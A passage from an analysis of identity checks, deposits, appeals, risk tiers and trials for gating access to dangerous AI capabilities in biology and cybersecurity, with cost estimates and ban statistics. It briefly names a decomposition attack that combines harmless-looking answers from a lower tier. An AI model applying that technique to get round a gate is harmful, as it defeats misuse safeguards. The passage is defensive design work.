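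Small deposits are more useful against people who need many accounts. If each account had required a $1,000 deposit, the network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts would have had to put up over $20 million, and would have lost money every time Anthropic banned an account. In the running example, requiring this deposit from everyone would cost legitimate users about $4.9 million a year. Requiring it only from flagged users would cost about $50,000, although some honest students wouldn't have $1,000 to put down.

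### Credentials that people can reuse

A security researcher who wants access from two developers currently has to satisfy each one separately, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identities. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes getting into Anthropic's programme immediately, then being turned down by OpenAI for personal research even though the Persona check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't escalate the case, and the researcher suspected a bug. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a credential that both companies accepted would have given the researcher evidence to cite in an appeal.

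If every legitimate user in the example wanted a second developer's model, a reusable credential would save them up to about $2 million. This is difficult under the current rules because Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, student cards or employee badges. Physical documents may be harder to fake on camera, so a reusable credential would have to be at least as hard to forge.

A credential can also reveal less about its owner. A trusted organisation could check someone's passport and job once, then give them a digital credential. The developer would see only a code number and confirmation that the holder is a verified biologist, not a name. The organisation would keep the link between the code and the person, and disclose it only under a court order.

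That last step is essential because if nobody could ever connect the code to a person, the chance of punishment would fall to almost zero and the 15 malicious users whom the identity check deters would apply. A credential that protects honest users' privacy but lets a court trace the holder with a warrant should deter about as well as a passport, as long as attackers believe that courts will use that power.

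The organisation could also give each person only one code per developer, so that someone a developer had banned couldn't come back under a new one. But a thief could use a single stolen credential everywhere until somebody noticed.

### Help for people who lack documents

Earlier, 5% of legitimate users lacked standard documents, and proving who they were cost them $400 each, or about $1.8 million in total. Suppose the developer spends $90 per person on staff who explain what other evidence would count and contact referees. If this cuts each applicant's cost to $100, the group's total falls to about $0.5 million, and the developer spends about $0.4 million on staff.

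Wybitul similarly suggests manual approval for researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates, while the developer works with local authorities on a permanent solution. Manual approval could become the easiest way in. Staff can help an applicant find evidence, but someone else should decide whether it is good enough.

### Appeals

Suppose the developer refuses flagged users but lets them appeal, that each appeal takes $50 worth of the user's time, and that 80% of legitimate appeals succeed. The cost to legitimate users falls from $1.0 million to about $0.25 million. If 10% of malicious appeals also succeed, another 1.9 malicious users get in, so offering appeals is worthwhile only when *H* is below about $0.4 million. If the developer required better evidence and only 1% of malicious appeals succeeded, offering appeals would be worthwhile for *H* up to about $4 million.

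We can't tell how many refusals were wrong from the number of successful appeals. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and about 1.2 million if they were as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who did appeal.

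These figures cover bans for all kinds of violation, so they aren't an error rate for Anthropic's cyber or biology programmes. But they suggest that error rates can change quickly. In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, so about 3% of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that more of its bans were mistaken, or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

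Few people appeal refusals in American health insurance either. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals by private Medicare insurers, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Some of the refused requests may have only lacked a document.

When one of these insurers rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors cited by KFF suggested that this may make insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. An AI developer could similarly send rejected appeals to an outside panel that can see the evidence but not the details of the screen.

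OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users to contact support if the system repeatedly blocks work that is clearly harmless or authorised, and to supply the time, the model and, where available, a request number. That is reasonable for a repeated problem but a lot to ask for a single question. Anthropic is trying to prevent some wrongful blocks by considering signs that an account is trustworthy. This could help established users, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to thieves.

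### Tiers matched to risk

Most users may never need the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose only 10,000 of the legitimate users need the top tier and value it as the others do, and all 20 malicious users want it. If the developer applies both checks only to that tier, the checks cost legitimate users about $0.3 million instead of $3.0 million and still admit 0.25 malicious users on average. Adding the identity check to the screen is then worthwhile when *H* exceeds about $0.27 million.

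This works only if the lower tier is safe without the checks. Attackers could combine harmless-looking answers from that tier (a decomposition attack) or understate what they need. Toh and Jain propose rating each system on its capability, how independently it acts, the damage possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating determines the tier, so a developer can't put a dangerous system in a lower tier by calling it educational.

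Even verified users don't need access to everything. *BioTIER* separates out questions about the most dangerous organisms so that a developer can keep them restricted for most verified researchers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a similar scale for biological data. At one level, the operator of a database would keep logs, limit how quickly people retrieve data and watch for unusual activity. At the next, it would also require accredited identities and hardware keys, and look for unusual patterns across several institutions.

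### What a developer should measure

To choose between these designs, a developer needs its own figures in place of the invented ones. Besides the breakdowns of drop-outs and misuse described earlier, the most useful would be:

- how long decisions take, including the slowest tenth
- how many refused applicants appeal, how many succeed, and how many of those who don't appeal turn out to be legitimate
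- how much time and money a skilled tester needs to beat each requirement
- how many approved accounts thieves take over or owners share
- how capable the best model without a gate is.

American insurers' reports show that published figures can be uninformative. KFF notes that insurers have to publish percentages but not the counts behind them. An insurer reporting that 0% of appeals succeeded may have received no appeals. An insurer that exempts its most reliable doctors from needing approval may appear to refuse a larger share of requests, because the easy approvals no longer count.

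A developer can estimate wrongful refusals directly by asking reviewers to re-examine a random sample of refused people who didn't appeal, which is far more informative than counting successful appeals. If the reviewers examined 1,000 cases and found 100 mistakes, the true error rate among people who didn't appeal would probably be between 8% and 12%.

### A trial of access gates

Wybitul suggests that developers introduce checks for some users first to measure the cost to legitimate ones. Choosing those users at random would make the comparison more reliable. For example, a developer could randomly assign organisations whose members the screen flags to one of three processes:

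1. an identity check
2. an identity check with help by phone
3. an identity check and a letter from an employer.

The comparison should assign whole organisations to gate designs, because a person who gives up might otherwise borrow a colleague's account. The main outcome would be the share of people who get access and are still using it three months later. The phone follow-up described earlier would show how many of those who gave up were legitimate.

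If 80% of people completed one process and 75% completed another, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if people in the same organisation tended to behave alike, and even more to compare small organisations with large ones. Every process should meet the minimum security standard for the tier, so that the trial doesn't give anyone easier access to a dangerous capability.

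Such a trial couldn't measure misuse, because if one user in 5,000 is malicious, 10,000 participants would include only about two malicious users. The paid testers described earlier, using consenting volunteers' documents, could measure how easily an attacker can hide their identity, but not how many attackers the fear of prison deters.

The same testers could check whether the screen and the identity check fail independently. Suppose they run 400 attempts through both checks, and 100 pass the identity check and 20 pass the screen. If the failures are independent, about five attempts should pass both. If all 20 that pass the screen also pass the identity check, the identity check stops nothing that the screen misses, and the developer has little reason to require both.
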